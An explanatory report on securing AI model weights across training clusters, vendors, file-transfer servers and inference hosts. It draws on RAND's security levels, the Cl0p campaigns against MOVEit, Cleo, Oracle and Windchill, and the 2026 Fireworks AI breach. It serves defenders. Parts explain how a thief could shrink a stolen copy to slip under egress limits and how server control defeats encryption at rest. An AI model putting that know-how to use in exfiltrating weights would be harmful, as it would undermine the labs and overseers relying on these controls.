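# Protecting AI model weights in file transfer, storage and vendor systems

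## How model weights travel and what protects them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. The weights and a modest amount of code describing how they fit together are enough to run the model. A laboratory that keeps its weights private sells access to the model instead of copies. Customers send text to a server and get text back, and the lab can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close an account.

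A thief with a full copy of the weights escapes all of that, and can run the model on private hardware, retrain it and pass it on. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab has no missing object to recover. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, gives rough costs for training a model and for running one whose weights are already in hand. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

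### How large a copy is

A model's storage size is its number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes. One trillion parameters take 2 TB at two bytes each, 1 TB at one byte and 500 GB at half a byte. For example, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379.167 billion parameters and takes 758 GB, which is two bytes per parameter. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, lists Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 GB, which is about one byte per parameter.

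Kimi K3 is now a better guide to large open models than its predecessor, Kimi K2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB. At two bytes per parameter it would have been 5.6 TB, but Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format called MXFP4, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. MXFP4 adds one shared eight-bit scale to every 32 numbers, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1.49 TB. The rest of the download is presumably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. Moonshot nearly tripled the parameter count between K2 and K3, while the file grew by only about 60 per cent. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro also has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese finance exams.

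A training checkpoint, the saved state from which a lab resumes an interrupted run, is much bigger than the weights alone. The popular Adam optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) keeps two running averages for every parameter, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that a run cannot restart successfully without this optimiser state. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) counts twelve bytes per parameter, four for a high-precision copy of the weight and four for each of the two averages. A model of 166.7 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 TB per checkpoint. *TierCheck* (2026) counts fourteen bytes because it includes a two-byte working copy. At these rates, a checkpoint for a one-trillion-parameter model takes 12 to 14 TB, six or seven times the size of the two-byte weights. The ratio varies in practice. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports 923 GB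 for a full checkpoint and about 225 GB for the weights alone.

A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer's running averages and store the weights at lower precision. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume four bits per weight when they set limits on outgoing data, since models still perform decently at that precision. Even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some blocks of the network process any given token. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 TB in memory, so its useful size would be 200 GB or less, and an alarm tuned to a 12 TB checkpoint would miss a transfer that small.

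### Where the copies go

Copies start to multiply during training. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, and ran a scheduled job that copied completed checkpoints to Amazon S3, a commercial cloud storage service. Over the largest model's 450,000 steps of pre-training, that comes to about 1,800 saves and 90 long-term copies, each around 4.5 TB by the twelve-byte rule. The team planned to publish everything, but a closed lab with the same routine would have dozens of complete copies to protect in a cloud provider's storage before it released a product.

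Copies of the weights also exist in less obvious places. The *FlashNext-RL* team wrote full checkpoints to drives inside the training machines and exported a separate file of plain weights for serving and evaluation. The exported file is the more convenient target because a thief could run it as is. The drives are also a risk. RAND cites several companies that failed to destroy data on discarded hardware, and it lists leftover checkpoints among the copies that a security team may not know exist.

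After training, the weights go to the machines that answer customers' requests. These may belong to the lab, one or more cloud providers, or an inference host, a company that runs models for others. A processor can only calculate with numbers it can read, so the host's machines hold decrypted weights in memory for as long as they serve the model. Unless the hardware shields that memory, whoever controls the machine can copy the weights. An open-weight model may also pass through another company before it reaches the host. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a version of Kimi K3 for developers and inference providers, converted to a format suited to its own chips. These weights don't need to be kept secret, but a host that downloads this version has to trust both NVIDIA and Moonshot, the model's developer, because it runs numbers that Moonshot did not publish.

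Outside testers, who probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, can do much of their work by sending it questions. They then need no copy of the weights, though their logins are still worth stealing. Research on a model's internals is harder to arrange, since much of the popular software for it needs full access to the weights. RAND describes a way for researchers to fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, without holding a copy. Software on the researcher's side sends inputs, receives the final layer's results and sends back correction signals, while the weights stay behind the interface. RAND would open this only to trusted researchers, but a lab could in principle offer it to a vetted vendor.

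Training data flows the other way, from vendors into the lab. The published data behind K2-Horizon comes to 21.6 TB. Closed labs scrape much of their data from public sources and buy more from commercial suppliers, and contractors may write example dialogues, grade answers or build practice tasks. Those suppliers hold a readable copy of the data they made. Another copy may be stored in a managed file transfer product, which is commercial software, usually exposed to the internet, for exchanging large or sensitive files. Stealing training data does not give a thief the model, but a vendor's instructions can show what a lab is working on and how. In RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat such know-how as a separate asset. They judge it far harder to contain than weights because it is also in documents, conversations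 and people's heads.

The table sets out the usual arrangement at each stop. Contracts and products differ.

| Stop on the route | Who can read the data | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The lab; on rented machines, potentially the operator too | The lab or the cloud's key service, for disks; ordinary disk encryption does not cover memory |
| Checkpoint storage | The lab, and the storage service whenever it decrypts a file | Usually the storage service, acting for the lab's account |
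| Second data centre or cloud | The lab, and potentially each new operator | Often a separate key service at each site |
| Inference host | The host, in memory, while the model runs | The host, unless the lab releases keys only to hardware it has checked |
| Outside tester | Nobody new with query access; the tester, if the lab sends weights | The lab with query access; the tester after a transfer |
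| Fine-tuning vendor | Nobody new behind an interface; otherwise the vendor | The lab behind an interface; otherwise the vendor |
| Data vendor | The vendor, its subcontractors and often the transfer service | The vendor or the transfer service |

### Theft, alteration and unauthorised use

Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, and for the reasons above it is permanent.

Alteration is a loss of integrity. An intruder who can write to stored weights, training data or the surrounding software may change how a model behaves without taking anything. The lab can repair this by restoring a clean copy if it notices the change, has kept such a copy, and can tell which copy is clean. If the bad data went in before training, the lab may have to train the model again.

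Unauthorised use leaves the weights where they are. Someone obtains a password, a contractor's account or a stray access key and runs the model without permission. The lab can cancel the credential within minutes of finding out, which ends the access but does not undo what the intruder has already done with the model.

Unauthorised use can become theft, because someone with enough of a model's answers can train an imitation of it or try to work out its weights. RAND counts both as ways of stealing a model and notes that researchers had already recovered one component, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models through ordinary access. Some experts RAND consulted thought recovering the weights this way would be very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible. RAND's study covers theft, copying and mimicry but not integrity or the misuse of legitimate access, so a lab could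 score well on its scale and still train on data altered by someone who broke into a vendor's systems.

### What each control does

Encryption in transit and at rest prevents someone who taps the network or steals a disk from reading the data. But the service handling the data usually holds the keys, so an intruder who takes over the service, or a valid account on it, gets readable files.

With sender-held encryption, the owner encrypts the data before upload, using keys that the transfer or storage service never receives. A breach of the service then exposes only encrypted data. This works well for storage and delivery but protects much less during inference, because the host has to decrypt the weights to run them.

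Two hardware techniques address that gap. Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. In hardware attestation, a processor produces a signed statement showing which hardware and software are running. The lab releases the key to the weights only after checking this statement. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, though RAND described it as at an early stage and not ready for production.

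Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and process used to build a software package. A lab can check this record and reject packages that did not come from the expected build system. This check cannot detect malicious code that was already in the source.

Model signing creates a cryptographic signature for the model files that lets a recipient detect any change and check who signed them. It does not keep the weights secret, and a stolen copy still passes the check. It also does not show that the weights were sound before they were signed.

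The remaining two controls limit what an intruder can do once inside. Segmentation divides networks, accounts and storage so that access to one part gives no access to the others. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. This slows the theft of weights because they are large, but the delay is shorter if the thief can make a smaller copy that is still useful.

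Engineers use "attestation" for both a processor's statement about a machine and the signed record of a software build. The first, hardware attestation, shows whether the machine is the expected chip running the expected software at the time of the check. The second, build provenance, shows which source and build system a package came from. Either can pass while the other fails. A properly attested server will run a malicious package if that package is on its approved list, and a package with sound provenance can run on a server whose operator is reading the memory. A supplier's promise of "attestation" therefore tells a customer little until it is clear which of the two the supplier means.

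### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 framework provides a common scale for judging such controls. It is based on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff from frontier AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Most have real precedents. RAND included a vector without public evidence if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several reported non-public cases.

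It then sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions but rename the security levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish weight security from the security of know-how.

| Capacity | Resources for one operation, roughly up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
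| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders with fewer means but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
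| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, and it did not place any lab on the scale. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale also defines attackers by their staff, time and budget, so anything that makes skilled work cheaper moves an attacker with a given budget up a category.

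Supply chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches the target through a supplier, a software component or a service, form one of the nine categories. RAND divides them into three vectors:

- **Services and equipment the organisation uses.** In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's own vendors. That opened a path to 366 companies.
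- **Code and infrastructure built into the organisation's own software.** This covers open-source packages, libraries and development tools.
- **Vendors with access to information.** Intruders entered the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor and exposed tens of millions of security clearance records.

RAND lists a fourth vector, deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain, among the AI-specific attacks. In its example, from December 2022, someone replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models, with a malicious package that extracted data from the machines it infected. The stray copies held by third parties fall under another category, attacks that bypass the main security system.

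Experts disagreed widely in 2024 about how feasible supply chain attacks were. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' panel gave software supply chain attacks high scores for every class of attacker, including amateurs, but thought hardware compromise was much harder for the two weakest classes. The panel was scoring the theft of know-how, but a malicious software package gives an attacker access whether they want to steal know-how or model weights.

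RAND's demands on suppliers rise with each security level. At SL1 a lab checks the reputation of important software before adopting it, and at SL2 its security team reviews every new vendor. The demands rise sharply at SL3, where any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the lab's own security, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. Taken literally, the ban on third-party access rules out giving readable weights to an outside inference host, although RAND still permits storing weights in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other organisation shares. SL4 requires all software to meet a strict standard of build provenance. SL5 allows only software and hardware that is made in-house or comes from extremely reliable sources.

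For any particular breach of a third party, five questions get from the event to the right control:

1. What did the third party hold: weights, training data, credentials, or only a connection to somewhere else?
2. What kind of weakness let the intruder in?
3. What left, and could anyone read it?
4. How did someone notice, and how long after the intrusion began?
5. Which control would have changed the outcome?

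## The file-transfer breaches from Accellion to MOVEit and after

Managed file transfer servers are exposed to the internet and hold files from many organisations, and a criminal group called Cl0p specialises in stealing files from them. From late 2020 to the end of 2024, it stole from customers of four such products: Accellion FTA, GoAnywhere, MOVEit Transfer and Cleo. It has since moved on to other business software that stores valuable files.

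Cl0p appeared in 2019 as ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Since 2021 the group behind it has mostly stolen data instead and demanded money for not publishing it, according to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory that the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued about the MOVEit thefts. The name may cover more than one gang. In *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the thefts to a group that Google tracks as FIN11, but they have also seen at least one other group use Cl0p's ransomware and leak site.

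The incident response firm Coveware describes Cl0p's method in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). Cl0p buys an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw for which the vendor has no fix yet, in a widely used file transfer or storage product. It breaks into as many installations as it can before anyone notices, copies as much data as it can, and then separately extorts the affected organisations, which can number in the hundreds.

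### Accellion and GoAnywhere

Accellion's File Transfer Appliance was already a legacy product when Cl0p attacked it in 2020 and 2021. The group used several zero-days to install a web shell, a small program on a web server that an intruder controls through web requests. The shell used the appliance's database to steal the data stored there.

In late January 2023, Cl0p attacked Fortra's GoAnywhere next, again through a zero-day. The group claimed about 130 victims over ten days, though it had reason to inflate the number. The FBI and CISA report that investigators found no sign of the intruders moving from GoAnywhere into the victims' wider networks. The transfer servers already held enough data to extort their owners, so the intruders didn't need to go further.

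Cl0p then spent several weeks sorting through the files before it sent ransom notes to the victims' senior executives. Because it copied the files before examining them, an obscure file name would have been little protection.

### MOVEit Transfer

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer, made by Progress Software, to exchange files with customers and suppliers. The server stores the files, along with a database of users and records. Some installations are linked to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

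The weakness was an SQL injection flaw, which let text submitted by a visitor run as an instruction in the application's database. Nobody outside Cl0p is known to have been aware of the flaw when the group began using it on 27 May 2023. The intruders used it to install a web shell disguised as a normal part of the product. Through the shell they could search the database, download stored files, create an administrator account and read the server's Azure settings. Those settings may also have given them access to linked cloud storage, depending on what each installation kept in them.

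The new accounts made cleanup harder because they were stored in the database. A victim who rebuilt the web server but kept the old database would have left the intruders with a working login.

Progress's bulletin on the flaw is dated 31 May, four days after the attacks began. CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 June, and the joint advisory followed on 7 June. Four days was quick compared with the later campaigns, but still too slow to prevent theft on a large scale. The thieves took vast amounts of information from thousands of organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cleo Patches Exploited Flaw as Security Firms Detail Malware Pushed in Attacks*. Assured (2025) puts the number of organisations at over 2,000. Some of those thefts may have happened after 31 May, from servers whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

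### Cleo

Cleo sells three file transfer products, Harmony, VLTrader and LexiCom. In late October 2024 it released an incomplete fix for a flaw that let visitors without an account upload and download files at will. The security firm Huntress reported in its *Threat Advisory* that intruders were breaking into Cleo servers in large numbers and that fully patched servers were still vulnerable.

Huntress found evidence of attacks from 3 December, with a sharp rise on 8 December. It had seen at least ten compromised businesses, mostly in consumer products, food, trucking and shipping. On some servers the intruders had begun to map the company's internal network. Huntress explained the problem to Cleo on 9 December and advised customers to put their servers behind a firewall until a better fix arrived.

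That fix came on 11 December. The remaining flaw let a visitor without an account run commands on the server by exploiting a default setting, according to Cleo's *Patch Version 5.8.0.24 Made Available*. The same day, the Canadian government issued an alert, *Vulnerability impacting all versions of Cleo VLTrader, Harmony, and LexiCom software* (2024).

Early reports blamed a different gang, Termite, before Cl0p claimed the Cleo attacks. Cl0p has since added over 350 victims to its leak site, according to ITPro's *Cleo attack victim list grows as Hertz confirms customer data stolen*. Far fewer organisations have confirmed a theft. Among those that have, Chicago Public Schools notified 700,000 people and Western Alliance Bank notified 22,000.

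The car rental company Hertz is the best documented victim. It used Cleo "for limited purposes" and learned in February 2025 that intruders had taken customer data in October and December 2024, according to The Record's *More than 100,000 had information stolen from Hertz*. The data included driving licences, payment cards and some Social Security numbers. Hertz's notices to Texas and Maine together covered about 100,000 people. The national total was about ten times that, according to Comparitech's *Hertz notifies 1 million people of data breach*.

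Hertz's investigation found that the intruders never touched the company's own network. In terms of the five questions, segmentation either worked or was never tested, but the intruders still took the data. If the October date is right, at least one customer was losing data about six to ten weeks before a working fix existed, rather than the eight days that Huntress's evidence implies.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

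In 2025 Cl0p turned to Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run finance, purchasing and personnel. Like file transfer products, it can be reached from the internet and stores sensitive data. Ukhanov and colleagues found that the attacks had begun by 9 August, and saw suspicious traffic from 10 July. The extortion emails began on 29 September, and some included genuine lists of the victims' files. Oracle first suggested that the thieves had used flaws it had fixed in July, then released an emergency patch on 4 October. The intruders breached more than 100 organisations, including Logitech and Harvard University, according to SC Media's *New Clop ransomware campaign sets sights on Gladinet CentreStack servers*.

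Cl0p next targeted Gladinet CentreStack, which turns a company's existing file servers into a private cloud drive. On 19 December, Paganini (2025) reported the attacks in *CLOP targets Gladinet CentreStack servers in large-scale extortion campaign*. Researchers could see more than 200 possible targets online but did not yet know which flaw Cl0p was using.

The 2026 campaign is closer to what an AI lab would worry about. Cl0p attacked Windchill, PTC software that manufacturers use to manage product designs. The internet-scanning firm Censys reports in *A Chill in the Air* that the attacks probably began in early June. PTC disclosed the flaw on 17 June and began releasing patches the next day, and victims started receiving emails on 20 July. Censys had seen fewer than 100 Windchill installations on the open internet, so a product doesn't have to be common to attract this sort of attack.

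By 19 August Cl0p had named more than 40 organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (2026). The group claimed to have taken between 1 GB and several terabytes from each, including blueprints and engineering documents. Shell, Philips and Fiserv said they were investigating, but none had confirmed a significant breach. The volumes are technically plausible but rest only on Cl0p's claims.

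Other intruders go after similar products. In August 2026 CISA added a flaw in the file-sharing software ownCloud to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, after attackers had used it to take 176 files from a Philippine nuclear research body, according to The Hacker News' *ownCloud Flaw Exploited to Steal Nuclear Records From Philippine Research Body* (2026). The theft was presumably tiny by volume, but the number of files is a poor measure of their value.

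Both MOVEit and Cleo needed further security fixes in 2026. Help Net Security's *Critical MOVEit Automation auth bypass vulnerability fixed (CVE-2026-4670)* reports that Airbus researchers privately reported a flaw that let intruders bypass the login in MOVEit Automation, a companion to MOVEit Transfer. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 1,440 vulnerable installations connected to the internet. No attacks using the flaw had been confirmed as of 7 May 2026, when a California state agency published *Authentication Bypass Vulnerability in Progress Software MOVEit Automation*.

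Cleo fixed a flaw in Harmony on 15 May 2026, and by 4 September someone had published a working exploit, though there was no confirmed mass exploitation (Antipov, 2026, *Cleo снова под прицелом. Эксплойт для Harmony уже работает, watchTowr ждёт атак*). Cleo's advisory gave no details of the flaw, as SecurityWeek's *Exploit Published for Fresh Cleo Harmony Vulnerability* noted, so customers had little reason to treat the May update as urgent. Customers who installed every update on time would have been safe from this exploit.

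That was not true of the earlier campaigns. The table compares the four for which the dates above allow a calculation.

| Software | First known attack | Working fix | Time without one | Installations on the open internet | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit Transfer | 27 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 | 4 days | Over 2,000 | Over 2,000 organisations |
| Cleo | October 2024 (Hertz); 3 December 2024 (Huntress) | 11 December 2024 | About 6 to 10 weeks, or 8 days | Hundreds | Over 350 added to Cl0p's site, mostly unconfirmed |
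| Oracle E-Business Suite | 9 August 2025 | 4 October 2025 | 8 weeks | Over 2,700 | Over 100 organisations |
| Windchill | Early June 2026 | From 18 June 2026 | About 2 weeks | Under 100 | Over 40 named by Cl0p |

### Why encryption at rest did not protect the files

Even if a transfer server encrypts everything it stores, attackers can steal all of it in readable form. Following one file shows why.

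The sender uploads the file over an encrypted connection that ends at the server, where the file is readable. The server encrypts the file with a key it controls and writes the result to disk. When the recipient logs in, the server fetches the key, decrypts the file and sends it over a second encrypted connection. A salesperson can therefore truthfully say that the file is encrypted in transit and at rest. But to deliver files this way, the server must be able to decrypt any of them at any time without the sender's involvement.

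An intruder who controls the server software can also decrypt files without breaking the encryption or finding the key, because the software will decrypt a file for the intruder just as it does for a customer. The MOVEit thieves seem to have done this. The FBI and CISA reprinted several detection rules for the web shell, and one suggests that the shell used MOVEit's own decryption function when it fetched files.

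The Windchill attacks are a second example, this time involving stored passwords. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm ReliaQuest found Cl0p's program could decrypt every credential in Windchill's keystore. Windchill has to read those credentials to connect to other systems, so anyone who can run code inside it can read them too.

Encryption at rest helps when a disk is stolen or a backup is lost, but none of these campaigns involved either. Nearly every supplier will say that it encrypts a lab's files, so the lab would learn more by asking whether someone with full control of the server could read them.

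### What would have changed the outcome

**Sender-held encryption** is the only control here that would have protected file contents from an intruder with full control of the server. The sender generates a fresh key, encrypts the file with it, and encrypts that key so that only the recipient can unlock it. The transfer server receives the encrypted file and the encrypted key, and can't decrypt either. If MOVEit's customers had done this, Cl0p would have got encrypted files, plus whatever the server recorded about them, such as names, sizes and recipients.

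For this to work, the sender has to encrypt the file with software that doesn't come from the transfer server, and has to get the recipient's key, or confirm that it is genuine, through a separate channel. Otherwise, the server is still a single point of failure. With this encryption, the server can no longer scan files for malware, search them or convert them, and a recipient who loses the key loses the file. This is a serious burden for a company that exchanges invoices with thousands of customers, so few would bother, but it is a much smaller problem for a lab that sends sensitive files to a dozen partners.

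Encrypting files with keys held by the sender would not have helped much with Oracle or Windchill, because those applications need to read the data that people work with inside them. It suits a service that only passes files along.

Deleting files quickly limits how much an intruder can steal. Suppose a server receives the same amount of data every day and keeps each file for 90 days. An intruder with access for four days, the length of the MOVEit gap, can copy the 90 days' worth of files already there plus four days' worth of new ones, for a total of 94. If the server deletes files after one day, the total falls to five days' worth, a cut of about 95 per cent. With eight weeks of access, as in the Oracle campaign, the same policy cuts the loss from 146 days' worth to 57, or about 61 per cent. Deletion works best when someone notices the intrusion quickly, and it must cover backups and forgotten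 folders to work at all. Owners need to know what files they have before they can delete them, and the FBI and CISA put an inventory of assets and data first on their list of actions.

For model weights, one complete file is the whole loss, so retention time affects the chance of a theft instead of the amount stolen. Suppose a lab sends a partner one model every 90 days, and a four-day intrusion happens at a random time. If the file stays on the server for 30 days, the intruder's chance of finding it is 34 in 90, or about 38 per cent. If it stays for one day, the chance is 5 in 90, or about 6 per cent. Deleting the file sooner takes very little effort, but 6 per cent is still a high risk for an asset that a lab can't get back.

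**Taking the server off the open internet**, as Huntress advised for Cleo and Censys for Windchill, would have kept out an attacker who works through every visible installation. The owner either accepts connections only from known partners' addresses or makes partners log in to a private network first. Cl0p would then have had to break into a partner or the private network before using its zero-day, and do so again for each victim, which would make a mass campaign unprofitable. These restrictions would not stop an attacker who wants one particular lab and has months to spend on it, and private-network gateways have had serious flaws of their own.

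This control also conflicts with the product's purpose, because many organisations buy a transfer server so that outsiders can reach it easily. The burden is again lighter for an AI lab, whose partners are few and technically capable.

**Separate storage credentials** would have limited the damage. The MOVEit intruders could read the server's Azure settings, including its storage credentials. If those credentials opened only a small area for files in transit, the thieves would have gained little beyond what they already had, but if they opened the organisation's main storage account, the breach could extend to everything in it. For a lab, this is the most alarming route in the series, because the main storage account holds the checkpoints. Preventing it takes little work, since the lab only needs to give the transfer server a separate account with no rights to anything else.

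Even perfect separation would not have protected the files on the transfer server itself, as Hertz found. Ukhanov and colleagues point out that these servers attract thieves because the valuable data is already there, so they don't have to move through a network, which is slow and risks detection.

Limits on outbound traffic might also have helped. Ukhanov and colleagues recommend blocking all non-essential connections from Oracle servers to the internet, because the intruders' programs needed those connections to fetch more tools or send data out. The rule is harder to apply to a transfer server, which normally sends large files to outsiders.

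### How much of this applies to AI labs

The victims of these campaigns lost business documents, product designs and personal data. There is no public report of a frontier model's weights being on any of the servers. Weights would probably seldom be there, because files of several terabytes usually travel by other means, such as direct copying between clusters or, as with K2-Horizon's checkpoints, into a cloud provider's storage. A lab that moves weights this way doesn't need a web page where partners log in to download them.

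Size alone would not have protected the weights, though. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the shortest gap in the table lasted four days. If Cl0p took several terabytes from some Windchill victims, as it claims, it has already stolen more than 1.56 TB from a single organisation.

The smaller files around a model are more likely to be on a transfer server than the model itself. Besides a data vendor's deliveries, they might include a tester's report on the model's weaknesses, which would be useful to someone planning to misuse it. A fine-tuning vendor might send back an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model and is of little use without it.

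One flaw can also expose several labs at once. If a data vendor uses one server for deliveries to three labs, a single intrusion reaches the files of all three, however good their own security is. The labs may not know which transfer product the vendor has bought. They also have little control over what stays on the vendor's server after delivery, unless the contract sets a deletion period and someone checks that the files are deleted.

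RAND's SL3 ban on third-party access to weights covers a transfer service that holds the decryption keys, even if it encrypts the files. If the sender holds the keys instead, the service stores only data it can't read, which seems to satisfy the purpose of the rule. This protects the weights only during delivery. Once the recipient runs the model, the lab would need another safeguard, such as releasing the key only to hardware it has verified.

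The public accounts of these campaigns describe theft, but the same access would also have let the attackers alter files. An intruder who can run commands on a transfer server can probably replace a file awaiting collection. If that file is a batch of training data, the lab might train on the altered version without noticing. Sender-held encryption protects against this only if the recipient can verify who encrypted the file. Otherwise, the vendor can send a signature or fingerprint of the file by a separate route for the lab to check before use.

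In the GoAnywhere, Oracle and Windchill campaigns, victims learned of the theft when Cl0p wrote to them weeks later to demand payment. Coveware argues that this kind of extortion is becoming less effective, and SecurityWeek suggests that many Windchill victims refused to pay because much of the stolen material had little value. That may eventually discourage Cl0p, but it would not discourage a thief who wanted to run a stolen model. Such a thief would also have no reason to contact the victim.

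## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026

Fireworks AI is an inference host, so it keeps models on its own machines for as long as it serves them, whereas a file transfer server holds a model only briefly, if at all. Intruders got into the company's systems twice in October 2026, and it later told customers that the breach had affected some of their models as well as their data. This is the closest public case to a break-in at a frontier lab's inference host.

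### What an inference provider has to hold

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, which means that customers send text to a model it runs and pay for the answers, without buying chips or running servers. It mainly runs open-weight models. Bordeaux, in a profile for the investment firm Contrary, describes its market as businesses that want more control over their models but struggle to run them at scale. Its staff is small for the number of customers it serves. Bordeaux counted 304 employees in August 2026, while Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports more than 10,000 customers and a valuation of $17.5 billion in July.

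Each service requires the customer to give the provider data or credentials. To answer requests, the provider needs the weights in memory and a stored copy to load onto more machines when demand rises. To fine-tune a model, it needs the customer's training examples, and it must also store the checkpoints that the run produces. To test the result, it runs evaluation jobs that may have to call the customer's other systems, so the customer supplies API keys (passwords for programs). Fireworks let customers store such keys as environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.

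The base models on a platform like Fireworks are mostly public, so a thief gains little by copying them. The private material comes from customers, and their API keys may be the most dangerous part of it because they give access to systems that Fireworks doesn't run.

### Two intrusions and two bulletins

Most of the dates below come from company notices that David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, put in order.

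| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and starts containment |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin; Uber learns of the problem and cuts its connections |
| 23 October | A cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' development machines has a security incident |
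| 24 October | An intruder reaches those machines through the cloud provider |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks reports that the damage includes customers' models |

In the first intrusion, someone used Fireworks' internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. It has not explained how the intruder got the credentials, so nobody outside the company can say whether a stronger login, a patched server or a more careful employee would have prevented the breach.

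The second intrusion came through a supplier. Once on the development machines, the intruder ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the Fireworks bulletin quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Claims Journal reports that a person familiar with the matter put the breach at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin, reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day and saw no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

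The 9 November update reported effects on account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal ties those losses to the early October intrusion. If that is right, the reassurance in the first bulletin was already wrong when Fireworks gave it, and the second break-in doesn't explain the change. Fireworks was three days into its investigation at the time, so "no evidence" mostly meant that the investigation was incomplete.

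Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks now says it has found no effect on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products. This deserves more weight than the first statement because it followed a month of work with Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A plausible reason for the finding is that these products keep no customer data by default, as 杨 notes, so an intruder would have found less to take. However, the investigation was still going on when Fireworks published the update.

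### What "incomplete models" could mean

Some accounts of the update, including those of David and 杨, refer to incomplete or unfinished model *weights*. Fireworks' phrase, "incomplete models", is vaguer and could describe at least three things.

"Incomplete" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training runs. A checkpoint from late in a run may perform almost as well as the final model, so its theft could still be serious.

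It could also mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files. Developers usually split a large model across many files, and a thief missing half of them would struggle to run it. This is the mildest reading, but RAND warns that a fraction of a mixture-of-experts model's weights may still be useful.

The files could also be adapters, the extra weights from fine-tuning, which are incomplete because they need a base model to work. A stolen adapter is nearly worthless if its base is a closed lab's private model, but on a platform for open-weight models, the thief can download the base, and the adapter contains everything that was private.

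Fireworks' wording also leaves open whether the intruder read, copied or changed the files, how many customers lost models, and how large those models were. There is no public sign that any of the models came from a frontier lab.

### Uber

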